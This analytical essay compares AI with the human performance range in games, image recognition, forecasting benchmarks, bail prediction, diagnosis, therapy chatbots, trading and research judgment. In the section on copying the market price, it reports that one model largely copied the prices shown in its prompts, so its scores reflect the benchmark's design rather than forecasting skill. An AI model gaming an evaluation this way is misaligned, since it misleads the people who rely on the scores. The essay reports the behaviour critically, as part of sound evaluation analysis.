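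AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures the period from about 1956, when a program that could beat novices appeared on television, to 1994. In that year the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so 1994 may be slightly early.

AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) used a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five people without training had a median error rate of 19%, and the better of two trained people had an error rate of 5.1%. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015.

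The table adds a figure for the video game StarCraft from AI Impacts (2020) and one for poker from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

| Task | Start and end of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to about the best human | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
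| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | Above average to unbeatable | 18 |
| Image recognition | Untrained to trained human | 3 |

The games are evidence against the view that AI always crosses the human range quickly, but they can't show how fast it will do so in a profession. People compete at chess and Go for decades, which raises the top of the range, while hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, and the two trained people had practised on only a few hundred images. Crossing times also depend on how much effort and computing power went into each problem, so a short one could reflect a narrow range, rapid progress or both.

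The choice of milestones matters too. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance and counts AI as superhuman once programs had halved it. By that measure, AI took four years to go from beginner to superhuman, from 2013 to 2017. The choice could matter far more for a profession in which experts barely outperform novices. An AI system might match the typical expert almost as soon as it matched a novice, then take years to match the best expert.

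### The argument from irreducible error

An AI that reaches the top of the human range may not be able to go much further. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that in many tasks, most of the remaining error cannot be removed because the world is partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. They regard chess as an exception because it rewards calculating faster than people can.

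From this, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they compare AI especially with teams of people who have simple automated tools. For persuasion, they discount tests in which people only have to say they agree with a claim, or give up a £20 bonus to charity, because these tests are weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

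In terms of the three explanations, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the best-prepared people are near the ceiling. The poor results of Tetlock's average expert don't refute this, because those experts worked alone and without tools. But the prediction is hard to test precisely because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, it isn't clear how much allowance to make for small human failings such as poor calibration. In the forecasting tournaments, about half of the superforecasters' modelled advantage over untrained individuals came from reduced noise, a category that included overconfidence. A generous allowance for such failings could therefore exclude much of what a machine would do better.

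On a podcast from EFF, a digital rights organisation, Narayanan distinguished two limits on professionals. Doctors are limited by how much medical research has taught them about the body and about drugs. Writers may have reached a true ceiling, because it isn't clear what much better writing would be. Only the first limit can be reduced. In the learning model, new medical research is like discovering another cue or more outcomes, so it lets doctors make better predictions. If AI can speed up that research, a lack of knowledge won't keep AI near the human level for long.

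*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that people have previously mistaken the limits of human ability for limits on what is possible. Researchers' predictions of protein structures had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that people had spent years on. These examples show that a long period without improvement is poor evidence that improvement is impossible. They are less relevant to predicting elections, because chance events may decide a close vote but don't affect whether a proof is valid.

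Sports and films offer evidence on tasks with more randomness. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and others in which prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that the simple models may already have been close to the limit of what can be predicted. But a small reduction in error can still reflect useful skill. In sports, the markets' gain over a model that used home advantage and the teams' records was half as large as the gain from adding those records to the model. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so sports are probably harder to predict than most subjects.

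### Crossing the range and going far beyond it

The time it takes to cross the human range depends on the range's width, while the final lead depends on how much improvement is possible above it. A fast crossing can therefore occur without a large final lead, and vice versa.

Chess programs crossed the human range slowly and then went far beyond it. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put people back ahead. Astral Codex Ten reports that the handicap needed has since grown to about 2.4 pawns, and that three pawns is roughly three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

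In image recognition, by contrast, programs crossed the human range in a few years, but they could beat a person with a 5.1% error rate by at most 5.1 percentage points. The possible margin was even smaller because some of the official labels were wrong or ambiguous. The creators of a 2016 program with an error rate of about 3.3% sorted its errors by type, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* attributes only 43% of them, or about 1.4 points, to real mistakes by the program.

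In a profession where everyone is near the ceiling, AI could quickly catch up with the best practitioners but never outperform them by much. Where weak feedback keeps people well below the ceiling, AI could catch up just as quickly and then improve much further, if someone gives it data on the outcomes that practitioners never see. Where everyone is near chance, a program can match the experts by simply predicting the base rate, so matching them isn't evidence of intelligence.

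Forecasting should help show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because AI has already reached about the level of superforecasters on one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The blogger Scott Alexander generally disagrees with them but had not found a decisive refutation of this prediction. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he proposes watching whether AI keeps improving at forecasting. If it levels off near the best human forecasters, people may also be near the limit in skills such as persuasion and research. If it keeps improving, we should expect it to surpass people in those skills too. But a plateau would be ambiguous, because AI might stop improving well below the ceiling for lack of data or better methods.

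## Testing AI against the human range in forecasting

Forecasting provides the best measurement of AI crossing the human range, because researchers have scored laypeople, superforecasters and AI systems by the same rule. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test. Every two weeks, an automated system releases new questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no AI model can have seen the answers in its training data.

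Half of the questions are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The rest are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated statistics. One might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The overall score is the average of the mean Brier scores for the two types.

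For the human comparison, 500 members of the public each answered 20 questions from a pool of 200 in July 2024, and 39 superforecasters worked on the same pool for nine days. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast on each question, based on about 49 members of the public and eight superforecasters. The best AI model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Forecaster, July 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
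|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best model, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Best model, not shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The model scored about the same as the public overall. On dataset questions, its score was more than 40% of the way from the public's to the superforecasters', but on market questions it did worse than the public even when given the market's forecast.

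### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters have not answered any ForecastBench questions since 2024, so their scores have to be compared with those of newer AI systems on different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjustment for difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

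Suppose the average difficulty is 0.10. A forecaster who scores 0.15 on a question with a difficulty of 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.05. Another who scores 0.03 on a question with a difficulty of 0.02 gets 0.11, which is worse. For dataset questions, the difficulty is estimated from how all the forecasters did. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

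In March 2026, ForecastBench began reporting scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

### The crossing time

By October 2025, the public median had dropped to 22nd place on the leaderboard (*AI forecasting in 2026*). The best systems run that month trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). In March 2026, the superforecasters led by 70.6 to 67.9 on the new index (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*). AI matched them on dataset questions in May and nearly matched them overall in July.

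These scores are enough to calculate a crossing time. In 2024, the gap between the public and the superforecasters was 0.121 − 0.096 = 0.025. Both groups answered the same questions, so adjusting for difficulty shifts their scores equally and doesn't change the gap. Bastani and colleagues give adjusted scores of 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one released a year later, an improvement of 0.015 a year.

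crossing time = 0.025 / 0.015 = 1.7 years, or about 20 months

The actual dates give a similar result. The best model was level with the public on 21 July 2024, and the system that came closest to the superforecasters, from the company Cassi AI, was entered on 10 May 2026, almost 22 months later. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which was much closer on this benchmark.

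AI crossed the human range in forecasting much faster than in chess or Go, partly because the range was narrow. If 30% of events happen, always forecasting 30% gives a Brier score of 0.21. The public median improved on that baseline by more than three times its gap to the superforecasters.

The median forecast of 49 people is usually more accurate than the forecast of one of them, so AI probably passed the typical layperson before July 2024, and the full human range is wider than 0.025. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing a single model with a median of superforecasters is equally unfair. That was a good objection to the early results, but Cassi's system also combines several models. ForecastBench did not test professional political analysts, so nobody knows when AI passed Tetlock's average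 expert.

### The parity result of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, although the superforecasters still ranked first overall. In tests comparing each system's accuracy with the superforecasters', the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

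A p-value of 0.14 doesn't rule out a real lead for the superforecasters. The case for Cassi is stronger because its system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The institute warned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that many confidence intervals overlap substantially, which is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

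### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes its early 2026 contest. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their track records and gave them three days to answer each of 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

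The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was its members' median. Metaculus then calculated a head-to-head score:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score −22; a score of zero is a tie. The last column below converts each average score into how much less probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome than the professionals did, as if every question had a yes-or-no answer.

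| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.3% |

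The last interval is a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

For a year, the bots made no progress against the professionals. They may have fallen further behind, but the intervals for those four seasons overlap, so the decline could be chance. The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be chance. ForecastBench's adjusted scores were steadily improving during the first four seasons, though someone who had looked only at the bots' results against the professionals could reasonably have concluded that AI was stuck.

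Newer models and better software for searching for information and combining forecasts probably explain much of the jump. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that gave OpenAI's o3 model a single prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best single-prompt bot used a newer model but came only 18th out of 173, because other developers had learned to get better forecasts from similar models.

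The best individual human forecasters were still ahead of AI. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Their top four finishes in summer are more impressive because, with 274 bots competing, there were many chances for one to reach the top by luck. On this evidence, AI has reached the level of a team of professionals but has not clearly passed the best individual professionals.

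### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. In June 2025, the best bot came 25th, according to a press report quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In the next Cup, a bot from Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants. The Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) that a bot from another company, Preseen, came third in spring 2026, and that an AI won the Cup for the first time that summer.

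A month before that report, a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks it comes close, but he compares Cup results to exhibition matches. The winner of one season among hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as good, so repeated wins would be better evidence. The next Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

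### The human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the parity result. Its July 2026 reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, but the company says those in the study worked largely alone. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that the company's basic projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had.

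The company makes a fair point about the old baseline but overstates how isolated the superforecasters were. About halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. The superforecasters could not update their forecasts over the following weeks, but neither can AI systems, which submit one set per round. ForecastBench's result therefore applies to a single forecast by a small group, and a larger team that kept updating might do better.

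An old baseline could also favour AI if developers have adapted to the test. The dataset questions follow published templates, so, as Good Judgment points out, a company can practise on thousands of similar ones. The superforecasters did not have this practice.

The difficulty adjustment itself is less clearly unfair. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions, Dominus (2026) checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusual mix of questions. Correcting for the mix slightly raised their average lead over the market, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

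### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so an AI system can score well on market questions by copying it. The benchmark's managers, quoted by Good Judgment, found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

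Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the price. ForecastBench's own models typically scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. According to Dominus, submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than that.

Copying can't fully explain the best results. In August 2026, the superforecasters had a market score of 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6, both well above the score for copying the price they were shown. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one explained a forecast by saying the current price was "about right". But Cassi's system may also have looked up newer prices. In January, its developers described a step in which a model reconsiders any forecast that is far from the market's. This step improved the system's overall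 Brier score by almost 0.01.

The parity on dataset questions is harder to attribute to copying, because those questions have no market forecast to copy. A client who wants a forecast on a subject no market covers should give those results more weight, though many clients' questions have no convenient statistics either.

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. The scores use the price from the due date, although the essay says the entries lost to the price the forecasters were shown, which was ten days older. The later price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. An entry could therefore be more accurate than the price the forecasters were shown and still score worse than the later one.

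The test still matters for claims about superhuman forecasting. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint, similarly found that leading models added almost no information to the market price over two years, while superforecasters added much more in the one round available. It studied general models, so its finding may not apply to specialised systems such as Cassi's.

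### Luck among hundreds of entries

Cassi's system beat the due-date price by 0.022 on average, with a p-value of 0.004 when tested alone. Dominus treats this test as fair because the Forecasting Research Institute had already named the system. But the institute named it for its high position on the same leaderboard, so its selection may partly reflect luck.

About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. The luckiest of them would typically appear to beat the market by about 0.022, the same as Cassi's lead, even if none had a real edge, provided that their errors were independent and each had Cassi's margin of error. The errors are probably correlated because many systems answer the same questions, which would reduce the lead expected from luck. Cassi also did well in separate Metaculus contests, so its system is probably good, but the exact size of its lead here is not very reliable.

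The superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173, with a p-value of 0.017. Their result is less open to the same doubt because nobody picked them from hundreds of groups on this leaderboard, but it rests on only 57 settled market questions.

### Short-term questions

Most of the evidence covers forecasts a few weeks or months ahead. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but nobody can score those yet, and the 2024 comparison went no further than 180 days. Metaculus' spring questions concerned events between January and May 2026. Superforecasters have not shown much skill at forecasting many years ahead, so AI could match them at that range only because neither does well.

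Researchers can study longer horizons without waiting by simulating them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) had nine AI models read reports from a simulated world and predict its later development. The models read the reports almost perfectly but did worse the further ahead they had to predict. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so the weakest did worse than someone who always answers 50%. The human comparison was only a small pilot, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would do better.

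Good Judgment also argues that decision-makers ask about unusual situations with little data, while many market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, resemble dataset questions. It describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market, and says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. However, the test began in November 2024 and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight of these decisions a year, so the test covers few cases. Good Judgment also sells the human forecasts it is defending.

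### Signs of moving beyond the human range

A clear AI lead over superforecasters on the same new questions would be the most direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result as the evidence from ForecastBench.

The new round will need many questions to detect a small lead. On 57 questions, the measured gap between superforecasters and the market had a margin of error of about 0.017. If the gap between AI and superforecasters varies as much from question to question, a study would need about 330 settled market questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AI lead of 0.01.

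The choice of questions matters as much as the number. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. On questions this close to settled, even a much better forecaster would score about the same as superforecasters. If the market price is 4% and the true chance is 2%, a system that forecasts 2% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 better than the market's. If the price is 50% and the true chance is 70%, a system that forecasts 70% gains 0.04, a hundred times as much.

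Researchers could also average AI forecasts with those of the best human forecasters. If the average is more accurate than the AI alone, the human forecasts still add useful information. If including them stops helping while the AI keeps improving, the AI has probably surpassed those forecasters. It would be similar evidence if an AI consistently made money trading on prediction markets, provided the profits came from better forecasts and not just from faster reactions to news.

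De Neufville sees reasons to expect further improvement. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading election results in Amharic. Some bots still can't read web pages that people can, but fixing this software limitation should improve their forecasts.

AI would also have to do well on harder questions, such as what would happen under each of a government's policy options. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now using a strategy game to test forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed and compare the results.

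According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but AI went on to solve one. One surprise is weak evidence that a 5% forecast was wrong, but a system well beyond the human range should not repeat people's errors year after year.

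## Testing AI where outcomes are hard to observe

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on questions whose answers became known within weeks or months. Many professionals never get such clear answers. A judge who jails a defendant, for example, can't find out what the defendant would have done if released. If weak feedback keeps these professionals from improving, it might do the same to AI.

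AI avoids part of the problem because a program can be as consistent as a formula and can pool the recorded outcomes of thousands of practitioners. Those records also show how often each outcome happens, so the program's predictions are more likely to account for base rates.

Where nobody recorded the outcomes, developers often train and test AI on expert opinions instead, and the AI learns the errors that experts share. An AI trained on the opinions of the Chapmans' psychologists, for example, would have learned their mistaken belief that suspicious patients draw large eyes. Suppose an expert's rating of a case is the sum of three unrelated parts with equal variance: the truth, an error that all experts share, and a random error of the expert's own. One expert's ratings will correlate 0.58 with the truth. An AI that reproduces the average of thousands of experts removes the random errors,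 which raises the correlation to 0.71, so it beats the typical expert. Adding more opinions won't improve the AI further, because the shared error remains.

### The bail study

Sometimes a professional's decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A loan officer, for example, never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive beyond criminal justice, where researchers have studied it most.

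The best-known study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), predates today's language models. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. Kleinberg's team trained a program on past cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. In a simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk cut crime (in this study, mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The courts could instead have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

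The simulation estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. These estimates could be wrong if judges noticed something that wasn't in the records, such as threatening behaviour in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also compared lenient and strict judges, who received similar cases because the courts assigned them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 85 miss court. Strict judges release 75, and 11 miss court. From the lenient judges' 85, the program picks the ten it rates as riskiest to detain. The outcomes for all 85 are on record. If five of those ten missed court, then nine of the other 75 did, two fewer than under the strict judges.

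This comparison tests whether the program can choose additional people to jail, but not whether it could safely release people whom even the lenient judges jailed. The larger estimates of how many people could go free still depend on the guesses.

Some mistakes are visible without any guessing. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, judges released about half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%. That group missed court dates at 3.6 times the average rate and was rearrested at 2.4 times the average rate. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a later study in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting risk. The estimate leaves open whether most judges make such errors.

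Nobody has found a general solution. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions. The usual corrections also require each kind of case to have some chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requirement often isn't met when people are predicting the outcome that their decision hides. If doctors always withdraw life support from comatose patients with a certain test result, no record can show whether any of them would have recovered. An AI trained on those records would predict death for all such patients and appear to be right. A hospital can't check this by keeping a random sample of them on life support, the way a bank can approve a random sample of risky loans to see whether they are repaid.

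Feedback also affects how far people trail an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an earlier experiment in which laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as statistical algorithms. They got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms did better than people on three other sets of cases. The algorithms' lead was particularly large when people were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges get no such immediate feedback, so the earlier experiment probably made unaided human judgment look better than it is in court.

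### Diagnosis

Researchers can test AI on diagnosis by using past cases in which the right answer eventually became clear. In a 2025 Microsoft study, an AI system and 21 experienced doctors worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asking questions and ordering tests one at a time. The AI diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly, while the doctors averaged 20%. However, the doctors could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, as they would have with such patients. Most doctors would also never see cases this rare, which gave an unusually large advantage to a system trained on medical literature.

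On more ordinary cases, the gap is much smaller. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* reports that expert emergency physicians made the right diagnosis in 92% of cases, compared with 97% for one OpenAI model and 99% for two others. It concludes that there is no clear evidence that the AI models are better at diagnosis. The cases were also too easy to reveal differences between the models, so they can't show how far AI could outperform doctors.

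Both tests leave out patients who never get a definite diagnosis, because nobody could mark the answers. The best alternative is to measure what happens to patients. In another 2025 study, which covered almost 40,000 visits, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some clinicians an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had the assistant. But 3.8% of those clinicians' patients later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be chance. The stronger result therefore depends on doctors' opinions rather than patients' recovery, although most patients at such clinics recover anyway, which leaves little room for improvement.

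### Therapy chatbots

Patients in therapy trials report their own symptoms, so researchers can measure outcomes without asking experts. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and others, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

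A fall of 6.1 points is close to the average for therapists in the English services described earlier, but the patients were different and the researchers monitored the chatbot's messages. The comparison with a waiting list shows only that the chatbot was better than no treatment, not whether it was better than an hour a week with a sympathetic layperson or a therapist.

At least one trial, by Liana Spytska in 2025, compared a chatbot with human therapists. It randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones to the chatbot or to three hour-long psychotherapy sessions a week. Anxiety on one standard scale fell by 45% with the therapists and 30% with the chatbot. Few health services offer three sessions a week, so the chatbot might compare better with ordinary care. The trial also did not separate experienced therapists from trainees, so it can't show how the chatbot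 compares with each group.

A chatbot's developers could overcome weak feedback more easily than any therapist. One therapist sees too few patients to tell which of two similar treatments works better. With 100,000 users, the developers could compare two versions on random samples and have a result within weeks, if enough users completed the questionnaires. The test would measure short-term changes in reported symptoms, and what improves those may differ from what helps people over several years.

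### Backtests and live trading

A stock picker's results are easy to observe but depend heavily on luck. AI developers often use backtests, which quickly produce decades of results by applying a strategy to old prices. But a language model may have learned from its training data which companies later did well. Developers can also try many strategies on the same old prices and report the best. In a 2025 study, Weixian Li and others tested language-model strategies on more than 100 shares over two decades and found that the advantages reported in earlier, narrower backtests largely disappeared.

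Live trading removes the risk that the AI's training data included the outcomes, but it makes the results noisy again. In LiveTradeBench, another 2025 test, 21 language models traded on live market data for 50 days. Models with higher rankings for general ability did not earn higher returns, but returns over 50 days are very weak evidence about skill. If a portfolio has a tracking error of 6% a year, luck typically moves its result by about 2.7 percentage points over 50 trading days, while a true edge of 2% a year adds only 0.4 points. The luckiest of 21 unskilled models would finish about 5 points ahead of the market. AI traders, like human fund managers, will therefore need long live records to demonstrate skill.

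### Choosing between research proposals

Research is useful for studying the effect of feedback, because some research decisions produce a measurable result within hours and others may never produce one. Many decisions in AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI, are in the second group. Much of this research concerns future systems, so nobody can yet check whether a proposed project would help.

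*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI against human judgment. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The AI has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

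The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did this 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60% too. Fable 5 probably has some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason longer. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could easily produce.

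Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models systematically gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other pairs right.

The human figure of 77% needs equally careful interpretation. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgments after discussion, and reached 77% only on the selected pairs. A reader of a post introducing *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss their answers. One of the test's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers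 who have discussed the proposals.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research is better. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and the researchers make independent mistakes. For two of them to agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. An AI that always picked the better proposal would then score only 87%, and an AI that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. If the researchers share a mistaken belief about which methods work, they could agree 77% of the time while being right no more often than chance, and an AI that always picked the better proposal would score about 50%, the same as guessing.

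### Running the experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a kind of research judgment that gets quick feedback. They gave AI models and human experts eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a separate AI program wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip.

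Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time people and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the AI needs 20, the AI is twice as efficient. The human benchmark was strong because they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, paid them to read up on the subject beforehand, and used only the best human attempt on each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that benchmark (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

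| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the better of two proposals | Design and interpret a series of experiments |
| Criterion | An expert's preference | Performance on hidden test data |
| Feedback during the task | None | A score after each successful experiment |
| Human comparison | Other researchers after discussion | Best expert attempt on each problem |
| Best result for AI | 60%, compared with 77% for people | 2.3 times as efficient as people |

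The experts still did some things better. The strongest of them began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Neither the experts' solutions nor the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component.

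TasteVal also provides a rare estimate of how accurate predictions can get. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. To estimate how much of the error was unavoidable, they ran 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. The unavoidable error averaged at least 0.21 on their scale, while predicting that each experiment would score the same as the previous one gave an average error of 0.61. The best models' error was about halfway between the two. In most professions, researchers can't measure the limit this way because they can't rerun the same case, such as a patient's treatment or an election.

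### Does feedback explain the difference?

Feedback could help AI both during a task and during training. During a task, a model that gets a score can drop a bad idea and try another. During training, developers can reward a model for good answers only if they can recognise them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) writes that AI companies concentrate on automating tasks with a number to improve, while people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

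But the two tests differ in more than feedback. TasteVal gave models up to 120 hours to work on a problem, while the models in TASTE answered after reading two short proposals. The tests also used different models and compared them with humans in different ways. Choosing a project may also be harder than designing experiments for a project that someone else has chosen.

The best evidence comes from a variation within TasteVal, because it keeps the problems the same. On four of the eight problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and did not tell the models how they would be marked. Both models' efficiency fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 times for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether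 people's efficiency would have fallen as much without them.

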